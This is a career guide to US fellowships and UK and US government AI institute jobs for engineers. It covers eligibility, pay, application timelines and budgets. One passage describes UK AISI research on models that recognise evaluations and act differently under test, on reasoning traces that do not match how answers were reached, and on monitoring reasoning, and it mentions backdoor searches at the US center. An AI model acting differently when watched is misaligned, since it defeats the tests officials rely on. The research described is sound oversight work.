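# How engineers enter government to work on AI policy: fellowships and government AI institutes

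## The routes into government and who can use each

Engineers and scientists who want to work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy in government can enter mainly through fellowships or jobs at government AI institutes. A fellowship places an outside expert in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank for a fixed term, usually one or two years, and a nonprofit often pays the salary. Government AI institutes directly hire research engineers, research scientists and software engineers to test what AI models can do and brief officials on the results.

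Three US fellowships take engineers for AI policy work. TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists in Congress. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has run the oldest of the three, the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships, since 1973. The two relevant government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

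### Why governments look outside

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to recruiting engineers through ordinary hiring. In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal employees, went up to $195,200, and the scale for top officials went up to $250,600. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* compares those ceilings with a median of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. The institute is a think tank close to the Trump administration and arguing for its own reforms, but the ceilings come from the government's pay tables. The industry figure is less reliable because it comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay.

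Hiring is also slow, because the rules for most federal jobs require agencies to rate and rank applicants. Congress has created an exception, direct-hire authority, for occupations where candidates are scarce, and agencies may use it for technical AI roles through 2028. The America First Policy Institute thinks this makes it easier to choose a candidate but doesn't solve the larger problem of finding people who want the job. An engineer who joins may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Fellowships avoid some of these obstacles, since a congressional office that takes a TechCongress or Horizon fellow doesn't have to pay the salary or run a federal hiring competition.

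### Where the engineers sit

In Congress, fellows join either one member's personal office or a committee's staff. Indri Adisoemarta, a data scientist who had built semiconductor manufacturing models at Intel, joined Representative Doris Matsui's personal office, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. Ilona Bodnar, a data scientist who had worked at Google, joined the minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security committee to work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

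The executive branch, the departments and agencies under the president, takes far more AAAS fellows than Congress does. Of the 148 fellows in 2025–26, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, six of them in a special cohort for AI, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* (2026) lists the departments of Defense, Energy and State and NIST among the host agencies for 2026–27. A fellow can therefore work at NIST, which houses the US center, without applying for a job there.

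The British government launched its institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The center at NIST was called the US AI Safety Institute when it was announced in November 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

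### Fellow or employee

A fellow and an employee in the same office may do similar work, but they differ in who pays them, who directs their work and who can end their appointment.

An institute pays and directs its own staff, but usually one organization pays a fellow and another directs the fellow's work. Horizon pays its fellows' salary and benefits, while the host office, the office or think tank where the fellow works, supervises and directs everything the fellow does. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, its fellows receive a stipend from TechCongress but report to a senior staffer in the congressional office, such as the legislative director. AAAS administers its fellows' payments, using money from host agencies, foundations and scientific societies. Under AAAS's *Step 7*, the agreement at the end of its 2023 application form, fellows are responsible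 to the host office, must follow its ethics rules and need its permission to publish on their work there.

The published terms for fellows give the least detail on how a post ends. Both sides know a fellowship's end date in advance. AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff* commits the fellow to the first 12 months and makes AAAS staff responsible for resolving problems with the host, but does not specify who may end a placement early. It is worth getting that answer in writing before resigning from a job. Resignation is often necessary, and under the 2023 agreement, AAAS fellows coming from industry must resign from their company rather than take leave.

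Federal employees face a more explicit rule. According to a CAISI notice for a Member of Technical Staff, published under the center's previous name, a new hire may have to serve a one-year trial period. The job then ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". The agency considers its own needs as well as the person's performance. The appointment can then run for up to four years without a new competition. Because of the trial period, an institute job is not necessarily the more secure choice.

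### The filters

Most eligibility rules are strict, so an applicant can save months by first checking those that would take longest to meet.

**Citizenship and work authorization.** TechCongress takes US citizens and people who have or qualify for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a US programme for some immigrants who arrived as children. AAAS takes only US citizens. Dual citizens qualify, but current federal employees and active-duty military do not, according to Grantable's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, a listing that reproduces the programme's terms. NIST normally hires only US citizens, under the general rule for the federal civil service.

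Unlike the other US routes, Horizon asked only that fellows be eligible to work in the United States, in its notice for the 2027 cohort. A green-card holder can therefore join the programme, but may not be able to work in every host office. Non-citizens rarely obtain a security clearance, the permission to see classified information, so executive branch offices hesitate to take them. Congressional offices may take permanent residents but might prefer citizens. Non-citizens are easiest to place at think tanks.

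UK AISI is more open to foreign nationals than any of these. For technical roles, it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsors visas, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But applicants for non-technical roles need Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or another basis for eligibility under civil service rules.

**Degree.** Only AAAS has a strict degree rule. According to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*, an applicant needs either a doctorate by the time of application or a master's degree in engineering and at least three years of professional experience after it. AAAS asks for a doctorate in fields that include computational sciences and mathematics, so a software engineer with a master's in computer science should ask AAAS whether the degree counts as engineering before writing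 an application.

On other routes, a degree helps or doesn't matter. TechCongress welcomes bootcamp graduates and people with technical degrees at any level, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, and doesn't require formal training from applicants who have worked with technology professionally. Horizon values ability and knowledge above credentials. Applicants for the CAISI post could qualify only through experience, not education.

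**Experience.** TechCongress asks for two to six years of experience after the bachelor's degree for its early-career fellowship and at least eight for the senior one. People with seven years can select both and let the programme decide. Years in graduate school count towards the total, but internships do not. Horizon has three levels, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government*. Junior fellows typically have under three years of full-time work and no PhD, while fellows have three or more years or a PhD. Senior fellows, a level new for 2027, have twelve or more years and extensive leadership experience. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, not into government.

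The CAISI notice required one year of specialised experience at a level equal to GS-12, an upper-middle grade on the General Schedule, or GS-14 for the more senior version of the job. At the lower grade, software engineering experience could count in place of machine learning experience. UK AISI asks for evidence of good work rather than a number of years. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 notice for a team studying how to keep AI systems open to inspection, required both engineers and scientists to have a track record such as publications, blog posts or other public work. Engineers also needed some experience working with large language models at scale.

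**Relocation.** All three fellowships require fellows to live in or around Washington, and TechCongress rules out remote work because fellows support members of Congress at hearings and votes. The UK AISI notice specified three days a week in person.

**Clearance.** TechCongress fellows do not need a security clearance, although committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to host them. Whether AAAS and Horizon fellows need one depends on the host office, and waiting for it can delay their start. Clearance times vary, which is one reason the size of an AAAS class changes in its first months.

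Britain's vetting rules partly undo its open nationality policy. The 2026 notice required every hire to pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, the basic level of government vetting. AISI also stated a "strong preference" for people eligible for the next level, the Counter Terrorist Check. That check and the higher Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting usually requires ten years. So an engineer abroad can apply and get a visa, but is at a disadvantage against someone who already lives in Britain.

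**Calendar.** As of December 2026, the main application rounds for all three fellowships have closed. TechCongress will open its January 2028 round in summer 2027. Horizon's last two deadlines fell in late August, most recently on 30 August 2026, so its next call will probably come in summer 2027. The AAAS deadline is 1 November each year. Applications for 2026–27 opened on 1 September 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). If AAAS keeps to that pattern, someone who missed the 2026 deadline can apply from September 2027 and start in September 2028. The AAAS congressional AI cohort, which welcomes people from industry, now uses the same application form.

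Scientific societies run their own congressional fellowships alongside the AAAS programme, with their own application dates. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) fellowship, which offers a place with a member of Congress or a committee, may still be open, as it takes applications from 20 October to 15 January.

The institutes advertise jobs as they arise. In late November 2026, UK AISI had no open technical roles. Its careers page listed only a Workplace Technology Engineer job, working on the institute's internal systems.

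| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS | UK AISI, technical roles | CAISSI at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | US citizen or DACA-eligible | US work authorization; hosts may want more | US citizen | Almost any; sponsors visas | Normally US citizen |
| Degree | No fixed requirement | No fixed requirement | Doctorate, or engineering master's | None in 2026 notice | Does not count |
| Experience | 2–6 years, or 8+ for senior; 7 can select both | Under 3, 3+ or 12+ years by level; PhD enters at middle level | 3 years after an engineering master's; no minimum with a doctorate | Track record of relevant work | 1 year at GS-12 level or above |
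| Location | Washington | Washington area | Washington area | London; 3 days a week in person | Varies by notice; NIST is in Gaithersburg, Maryland |
| Clearance | None | Depends on host | Depends on host | Baseline check; Counter Terrorist Check eligibility strongly preferred | Varies by notice; drug test and financial disclosure |
| Next opening | Summer 2027 | Probably summer 2027 | Probably 1 September 2027 | No technical roles in late November 2026 | As vacancies arise |

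### Four applicants

A US citizen with a bachelor's degree and five years of software work does not meet the AAAS degree requirement. TechCongress fits, though this person will be near the top of its early-career band when the next round opens. Horizon fits at the middle level, which gives access to Congress, the executive branch and think tanks, if the applicant can show real knowledge of AI or another technology on its list. Self-study can count towards this. The applicant could also qualify for a NIST notice like the CAISI one, which is the only US option that might appear before summer. UK AISI is possible if the applicant has worked with language models, but unlikely otherwise.

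A green-card holder who works in machine learning is ineligible for TechCongress and AAAS, and normally for NIST as well. They can still apply to Horizon, most realistically for a think tank placement, which means working on policy from outside government. UK AISI is the only one of these routes that would take them directly into a government job, but it has the residence problem described above. Moving to London could also put their green card at risk, since permanent residents can lose their status after a long stay abroad.

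A new PhD who is a US citizen has the widest choice of routes. AAAS requires no work experience beyond the degree, but applicants must already hold it, so a student who expects to defend in the spring cannot apply the autumn before. TechCongress counts the doctoral years as experience, and Horizon admits a PhD at the middle level. NIST gives no credit for the doctorate alone, but the CAISI notice accepted both paid and unpaid experience and named technical AI research as a qualifying kind. This applicant should therefore describe the thesis as a year or more of research work, with dates and hours, rather than just list the degree. For UK AISI, publications from the doctorate can supply the track record. A new PhD without US citizenship is in roughly the same position as the green-card holder, and needs work authorization that lasts through the placement.

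An engineer who is neither American nor British and has no right to work in the United States cannot use the US routes, which leaves UK AISI. Someone who has lived in Britain for two years can usually meet the residence rule for the Counter Terrorist Check and competes on nearly equal terms with British candidates. An engineer applying from overseas can look for job notices where that check is only a preference, and ask the recruiter early whether the team can take someone who does not yet qualify. Horizon also runs a separate part-time course, the AI policy Career Accelerator, which is remote and considers exceptional international applicants (Horizon, 2026), but it is training and not a government post.

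## Applying for and completing a US fellowship

The three US fellowships differ most in when applicants find out where they will work. TechCongress fellows move to Washington and start receiving a stipend before they have an office. Horizon fellows look for an office in the spring and can keep their old job until they have an offer. Applicants for an AAAS place in the executive branch interview with agencies first and get a fellowship only if an agency wants them.

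### TechCongress

Applicants to TechCongress write two essays, one on their qualifications and one on their motivations, and a technology policy memo. They also send a resume of up to two pages and contact details for two references. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, the first reviewers do not know whose application they are reading, so applicants have to remove their name, photograph and LinkedIn address from the resume and keep their name out of the file name. They can list publications if they black out their own name, but TechCongress does not want copies of the papers.

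Few engineers will have written anything like the memo. One of TechCongress's selection criteria is "tech-translation", the ability to explain highly technical ideas to a non-technical audience. Judging by the criteria, a memo is weak if only another engineer could follow it, or if it explains a technology well but doesn't say what Congress should do about it. A pitch for software that the office could build would probably be weak too, because fellows advise on policy and do not build products. In June 2026, TechCongress released a video on writing the policy essay, which is worth watching before drafting because the programme gives no individual feedback on applications.

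TechCongress allows applicants to use AI, but points out that they all have the same language models and the same TechCongress website. A memo about a system the applicant has worked on is harder for other applicants to duplicate.

Candidates who pass the blind review have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one. TechCongress checks references before it makes offers. The process takes eight to ten weeks, so people who applied by the June 2026 deadline could expect an answer by early September. That left them about four months to resign and move before the January start.

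TechCongress does not always fill its places. For 2026 it wanted up to 20 fellows, ten each for Democratic and Republican offices. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 placements: eight with Democratic members or committee minority staffs, six with Republican members or majority staffs, and one with the House Appropriations Committee. During that cycle, TechCongress accepted late applications for a limited period and reviewed them as they arrived, without advertising this widely, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Someone who has just missed a deadline could still write and ask.

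The first three weeks of the TechCongress fellowship are orientation. Fellows attend workshops on legislative procedure, committee jurisdiction, memo writing and oversight investigations, then visit academics, advocacy groups and technology companies to hear how they see the main policy disputes. In weeks four to six, fellows look for a congressional office to work in. TechCongress sets up meetings with offices that want a fellow and uses its contacts to reach others, but fellows do most of the searching themselves.

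TechCongress reports that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but not every fellow gets to work on AI. Only nine of the 15 fellows in 2026 have AI listed among their subjects. La Chiara Landrum is helping the House Appropriations Committee run its proceedings more efficiently. Stephen Duraiswamy covers space, cybersecurity, energy, trade, financial services and education for Representative Matt Van Epps. An engineer who wants to spend the year on AI should ask each office what else it expects the fellow to cover.

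TechCongress's early-career fellows serve from January to October and spend about eight and a half months of that working in Congress, after orientation and the office search. Senior fellows serve until December. Early-career fellows can extend their stipend by two weeks, and senior fellows can extend theirs by a month, which is meant for writing and job hunting. Fellows rarely see a bill through to passage during the fellowship, and TechCongress judges success mainly by what they learn.

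TechCongress' website also lists an older fellowship that is closed to applications. Its page, *AI Security Fellowship*, describes one-year posts in federal agencies, starting in August or September 2024, to help carry out the 2023 executive order on AI. The fellowship required at least seven years of work or postgraduate study in AI, computer science or a related field, and fellows had to pass a federal background check.

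### Horizon

Horizon asks for much less writing. Most of the form consists of administrative questions and short answers of at most 100 words, according to a notice on a listings site, *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). The form does not save answers if an applicant leaves before submitting, so it is safer to draft them elsewhere. In answers this short, a description of one specific project and the policy question it bears on will probably be more persuasive than a career summary.

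Horizon's next steps are interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon planned to make most of its offers for 2027 by the end of November 2026, three months after the deadline.

Applicants choose one of three tracks: executive branch, Congress or think tank. Everyone goes through the same training and matching. Junior fellows serve for six months, while fellows and senior fellows serve for 12, and all three levels may be able to renew for a second term. Horizon expects to place senior fellows in jobs with more responsibility, such as leading a team's work on a subject or advising senior officials.

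Training runs from January to March. It lasts ten weeks, according to a notice from Rutgers University. The training is remote and part-time so that fellows can keep working or studying. Fellows learn how the federal government operates and practise writing memos and analysing policy. At the end they spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

In April and May, fellows decide which host offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers. Horizon reports in its recruitment notice that nearly 100% find a match, though this figure doesn't show how many got an office they particularly wanted. Horizon also has to find more hosts than it used to. It was training and placing 35 fellows in 2026, its largest cohort, after placing just over 80 in all the years since 2022,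 according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

Fellows usually start their placements in the summer, and those in the 2027 cohort must be able to start by August. Horizon pays no salary before the placement starts, even during the training, so it is safer for fellows to keep their current jobs until a host has made an offer and agreed on a start date.

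Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who don't need that preparation. It places them in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security, according to Ogar (2026) in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. The fellow track typically requires two to six or more years of relevant experience, and the senior track 10 to 15 or more. Private-sector work counts, including technical work at an AI startup or security firm. Unlike the main fellowship, it takes only US citizens. Nearly all the jobs are in Washington, though a few fellows may work remotely or from a city such as San Francisco where the agency has an office. The 2026 round closed on 22 July.

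### AAAS

AAAS fellowships start about ten months after the application deadline. Executive branch finalists must find an agency to host them during that time. AAAS's *2025-2026 Fellowship Cycle Calendar* (2025) gave host offices until 12 March 2026 to register and until 17 March to describe their positions and confirm funding. Finalists interviewed online from 20 to 24 April, and finalists and offices ranked each other by 29 April. AAAS staff made the first offers in May for a September start.

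Finalists may need to arrange some of their interviews themselves during interview week. In a post for AAAS, Andrea Henle, who became a fellow at the National Science Foundation in 2024, described starting the week with two interviews arranged and finishing with 11 after writing to other offices. AAAS releases the list of positions about a week ahead but does not let finalists email the offices until Monday afternoon. Some offices fill their schedules quickly, so Henle recommends having the emails ready to send. Henle also asked every office the same few questions, which made ranking them easier, and found current fellows more candid than the interviewers.

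Congressional fellowships work differently because scientific societies choose and pay many of the fellows. At the American Geophysical Union, a committee of former fellows and members with policy experience reads the applications, interviews the finalists and picks the fellow, according to AGU's *Review Process*.

AAAS called its congressional AI cohort the Rapid Response Cohort in AI until the 2026–27 round, according to Vanderbilt University. The AAAS cohort is unrelated to Horizon's similarly named programme. AAAS fellows in the cohort work on questions such as privacy, intellectual property and the effects of AI on employment.

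The Pathways to Policy Fellowship is also new. In a 2025–26 pilot, AAAS placed six people in nonprofits, companies and think tanks. The fellowship teaches policy work but gives no experience inside government, so it is a poor substitute for a government placement for engineers who want that experience.

AAAS fellows spend about a week and a half in orientation before joining their office. In the 2025–26 year, they had to submit a fellowship plan by early November, and AAAS staff visited them and their mentors over the winter. The fellow and the office had until 6 March to respond about renewing for a second year. A fellow who hopes to stay therefore has about six months to show that the arrangement works.

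### The fall in AAAS agency places

The number of AAAS fellows in executive branch agencies fell by 57% in two years, from 237 in the 2023–24 class to 102 in 2025–26, the latest class with available figures. Congress took 38 fellows in both years. The whole class shrank by less, from 276 to 148, and the new Pathways fellows offset a little of the loss in agency places.

AAAS gave no reason for the loss of 135 agency places in its announcement of the 2025–26 class. Security clearance delays are unlikely to explain a loss that large.

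Cuts at the agencies are a more plausible cause. More than 10,000 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left between December 2024 and the end of 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science*. Spending on scientific research and development contracts fell by 23% in fiscal 2025. The American Institute of Physics reported in March 2026 that NASA, which hosts fellows, had lost 24% of its workforce since President Trump took office. Agencies facing such cuts may have neither the money for a fellow nor the staff to supervise one. The number of fellows in Congress held steady, which fits this explanation because societies and foundations pay for many of those places. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the figures for two classes don't show when the decline began.

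The decline makes the interview week riskier for applicants. Someone can pass AAAS's selection and still find that the agencies they know best have no position that year. It makes sense to approach several agencies and ask each whether it has confirmed funding.

### Clearances and conflicts of interest

Fellows without a security clearance may be unable to join some of the offices that AI specialists most want to work in, including congressional committees that handle classified material. A member's personal office can be an alternative. Nate Owens, a 2026 fellow, works on AI and emerging technologies for national security in the office of Senator Eric Schmitt. For the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, Horizon prefers people who hold or have held a clearance, because several possible hosts require one and people who have already been cleared can start sooner, but it expects that some placements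 will not need one.

Financial ties are more likely to be a problem for someone coming from an AI company. TechCongress fellows must sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. The definition covers past, present and future work, board positions, consulting and other sources of financial support, as well as the interests of a partner or dependants. The government may also require a financial disclosure. An engineer who owns shares in an AI developer, or whose partner works for one, should raise this before accepting an offer, because the problem may otherwise come up after they have left their job and moved.

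### Pay for an engineer with five years' experience

The fellowships pay very different amounts for similar work. TechCongress (2026) lists the 2027 stipends for both its levels. Within the AAAS programme, scientific societies set their own rates for the congressional fellows they sponsor. The American Physical Society (APS), for example, offered $88,992 for 2026–27, according to the University of Illinois' *Now Open*. Applicants for agency places can ask AAAS for the current stipend.

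| Fellowship and level | Term | Pay, as an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress early-career, 2027 | 10 months | $78,000 |
| TechCongress senior, 2027 | 12 months | $100,600 |
| Horizon junior fellow, 2027 | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Horizon fellow, 2027 | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow, 2027 | 12 months | $190,000 or more |
| Horizon AI Rapid Response fellow, 2026 | Depends on placement | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
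| Horizon AI Rapid Response senior fellow, 2026 | Depends on placement | $250,000 or more |
| AAAS congressional fellow sponsored by APS, 2026–27 | 12 months | $88,992 |

An engineer with five years' experience would enter TechCongress at the early-career level and Horizon at the middle level. TechCongress raised its early-career stipend from $6,125 a month in 2026 to $6,500 in 2027, or $65,000 over the ten-month fellowship. A Horizon fellow on $130,000 a year earns about $108,300 in ten months.

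Benefits widen the gap. TechCongress reimburses up to $425 a month for health insurance, or $4,250 over ten months. If Horizon's $17,000 benefits stipend covers a full year, ten months of it is about $14,200. Pay and benefits then total $69,250 at TechCongress and $122,500 at Horizon, a difference of more than $53,000 before tax. TechCongress's larger one-off allowances offset very little of this difference. It offers up to $8,500 for moving, initial accommodation, travel, training and work clothes, while Horizon offers up to $6,000 for moving and training.

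An early-career TechCongress fellow also has to find a new job two months sooner than a Horizon fellow, because the TechCongress stipend stops at the end of October, or in mid-November with the extension. A Horizon fellow who completes the year receives $147,000 in salary and benefits.

If the same engineer is a US citizen with experience in AI security, the Rapid Response Fellowship would pay more than either. Its lowest advertised salary is $170,000 a year, or about $141,700 over ten months, plus a stipend for benefits. A congressional fellow sponsored by APS would earn about $74,200 over the same period, but must have a doctorate in physics or a related field, or a master's degree and three years of relevant work.

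Engineers can apply to both TechCongress and Horizon, but the dates make it hard to compare offers. On the 2026 timetable, TechCongress finished selecting fellows around the beginning of September, while Horizon made most of its offers by the end of November. An engineer offered a place at TechCongress, which pays less, would probably have to accept or decline it before hearing from Horizon.

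## Technical jobs at the UK and US AI institutes

Engineers at UK AISI and the US center at NIST spend more of their time building things than fellows do, who mostly advise. They mainly build evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Neither institute was advertising for technical staff in November 2026, so job notices from the past year are the best guide to future requirements.

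### The work

UK AISI's Model Transparency team studies whether officials can still trust tests of AI models. Some models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it, and the reasoning a model writes down may not match how it reached its answer. According to the team's job notice, which closed on 7 June 2026, research scientists design and write up experiments, and research engineers build the systems that run them. One sample project is a benchmark of how well people can monitor models by reading their reasoning. It relies on reasoning traces from several AI companies, which AISI can access but few other outsiders can. Staff may also review a company's safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough to release.

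The Societal Impacts team takes engineers from a wider range of backgrounds. Applicants can have experience in data engineering or full-stack web development instead of machine learning engineering, but they need to know enough machine learning to follow recent papers. The team studies how AI might help criminals, undermine trust in information or harm people's psychological wellbeing. An engineer there might build an experiment in which several people and AI models talk and play a game together, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* notice.

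Core Technology is closest to an ordinary software job. Its engineers maintain Inspect, the institute's open-source framework for running evaluations, and host models for the research teams. They might also fix Inspect during a test if an AI company changes its software interface. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* (2026) notice has no machine learning requirement, so the job is the most realistic of the three for a good Python programmer who has never trained a model.

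The US center combined much of this in one job, Member of Technical Staff on its Frontier Assessment team. The person hired would evaluate American and foreign models, build the evaluation software, track AI progress and work with other teams on cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. Briefing officials was one of the five listed duties, whereas the Model Transparency notice lists it only as something the work "could also involve". The US center also works more on foreign competition. Its remit includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

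### Pay, location and contract

UK AISI pays a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance that is nearly as large at most levels. The table uses the figures in the Societal Impacts notice and a pension contribution calculated from them.

| UK AISI level, June 2026 | Total salary | Base salary | Employer pension contribution, 28.97% of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | about £11,500 |
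| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | about £21,600 |

Most applicants are unlikely to start near the top of this scale. The Model Transparency team expected to hire at level 4, or perhaps level 5 for exceptional candidates. The AI Security Institute's general notice from spring 2026, *Research Engineer, AISI*, says new entrants should expect to start at the bottom of their pay band. It also lists a pension contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, or 28.97% of the whole salary. The other notices apply that rate only to the base, which would make the contribution about £12,300. Applicants may want to ask which is right before comparing offers.

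The US center's February notice for a Member of Technical Staff offered $121,785 to $197,200, according to a copy of NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). A research scientist job advertised two months earlier paid $120,579 to $195,200, according to CAISI's *Apply on USAJobs*. Each range covers two grades, and NIST did not give separate figures for them. A senior fellow on Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship would earn $250,000 or more, which is at least $52,800 above the top of the Member of Technical Staff range.

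The center has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, and staff work in person. For an engineer in the Bay Area, it could be the only US route that doesn't involve moving, apart from a few Rapid Response placements. UK AISI is in central London, though some staff can work from government offices in cities such as Edinburgh, Bristol and Salford.

The US appointment can last up to four years. The UK notices give no contract length, so applicants should ask about it in the first call with a recruiter.

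### How UK AISI selects people

Applicants to Model Transparency could face up to six stages: a CV review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. The general notice describes a shorter process, in which the talent team checks CVs and personal statements against published criteria and invites the best candidates to interview. Only people who reach an interview or assessment get feedback. The institute keeps successful candidates on a reserve list for 12 months and may offer them a similar job, so someone who passed in spring 2026 could still get an offer.

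Both kinds of Model Transparency applicant had to show that they could direct AI agents and check the quality of their work. Scientists also needed to write concise research proposals, choose productive questions and find flaws in other people's safety claims. The AI Security Institute selects software engineers on six areas, including verbal communication, teamwork and interpersonal skills. In its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* notice, it says it values "engineering ability, security instinct, and trajectory" above a long security career. The Model Transparency recruiters also encourage people to apply if they are unsure whether they meet the criteria. These details come from job advertisements, which don't show whom the institute ends up hiring.

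The institute's openness to foreign nationals varies by job, so overseas applicants need to check each notice. The general notice ruled out visa sponsorship, and the security job normally required five years' residence in Britain.

### The US notice, step by step

NIST opened applications for the Member of Technical Staff job on 3 February 2026 and closed them on 23 February. It used direct-hire authority, so veterans got no preference and every applicant who met the minimum qualifications was referred to the hiring official. Displaced federal employees whom NIST considered well qualified still had priority.

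Applicants therefore first have to get past the human resources office, and that depends mostly on the resume. NIST reads only the first two pages. Industry applicants probably won't find that length difficult, but they may not know what the resume has to include. An applicant gets no credit for a job unless the resume gives the months and years and the number of hours worked, which few private-sector resumes do. It also has to show four general competencies, including customer service. NIST counts anyone who uses the applicant's work as a customer, including colleagues, so an engineer can cite work on internal tools.

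The application then has four narrative questions. Answers are optional and unscored, but NIST encourages them. Applicants must certify that they wrote their answers in their own words, without help from a consultant or a language model. Someone who drafts everything with AI could break this rule by mistake, especially if they have just applied to UK AISI or TechCongress, which both allow applicants to use AI.

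NIST also requires a drug test and a confidential financial disclosure, which new staff file within 30 days of starting and then every year. People from AI companies will already have left their old jobs when they file, and they may then have to sell shares. It is therefore safer for applicants with large holdings to ask for an ethics review before resigning.

The biggest risk for someone leaving a secure job is that the new one may begin with a one-year trial period, which they may not pass even if they perform well.

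A separate CAISI notice for cyber experts would exclude most industry applicants. Applicants needed a current top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Offering to apply for one was not enough, because the person hired would need classified material immediately. Applicants also needed a bachelor's degree in computer science, or another bachelor's degree with enough mathematics, statistics and computing.

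There is no visible sign that the center has been hiring since October 2026. As of mid-November, its careers page, last updated on 30 September, listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real use, also takes people through the National Academies' research associateship programme, which has rounds in February and August. In December 2025, CAISI was also offering guest researcher arrangements and collecting expressions of interest through a form that did not count as a job application.

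### The budgets

The center gives no reason for the lack of vacancies, but its budget is small. Congress allocates it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That would cover about 60 salaries at the midpoint of the February pay range, with nothing left for benefits or computing.

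Other figures for the center's budget are higher because they include other funding. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes the difference to a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, split over two years. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, 2026) gives a figure of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, including the center's $10 million. The center's budget may be less than $10 million, because the budget text quoted by Federal Budget IQ gives it "up to" that amount.

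DSIT, the British department that runs UK AISI, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT 2025). At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, which matches the Associated Press's ratio. Transformer's estimate that UK AISI has almost six times the US funding fits the 2025/26 budget of £66 million and the US figure of $15 million, which includes the loan.

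UK AISI has a published plan to 2030, while the US center depends on Congress every year. But the UK plan sets a smaller budget than in 2025/26, and inflation will reduce its value further. DSIT describes the money as enough to maintain current operations and treats its figures as a guide. With more than 100 technical staff already, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, the institute may now hire mainly to replace people who leave.

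The US center could grow much faster if Congress increased its funding. IFP estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. In July, Transformer described one draft bill that would authorise $100 million and another, further along, that would raise the center's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, since they currently have no basis in statute.

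### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of running the US center in April 2026 within days of getting it. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna gave the same figure in a letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026). In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported, based on unnamed sources, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else.

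The reason is also disputed. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Post's explanation is plausible, because the administration was in a public dispute with Anthropic over the company's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. But the center doesn't seem to reject everyone from AI companies, since Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July.

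Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, succeeded Burns and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became the center's acting director, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Khanna's letter mentions reports that the White House had ousted Fall too, but elsewhere it calls his departure a resignation, as do MeriTalk and The Daily Signal. In November the center still had no permanent director. Someone who joined in spring 2026 could therefore finish the trial year under a director who had no part in hiring them.

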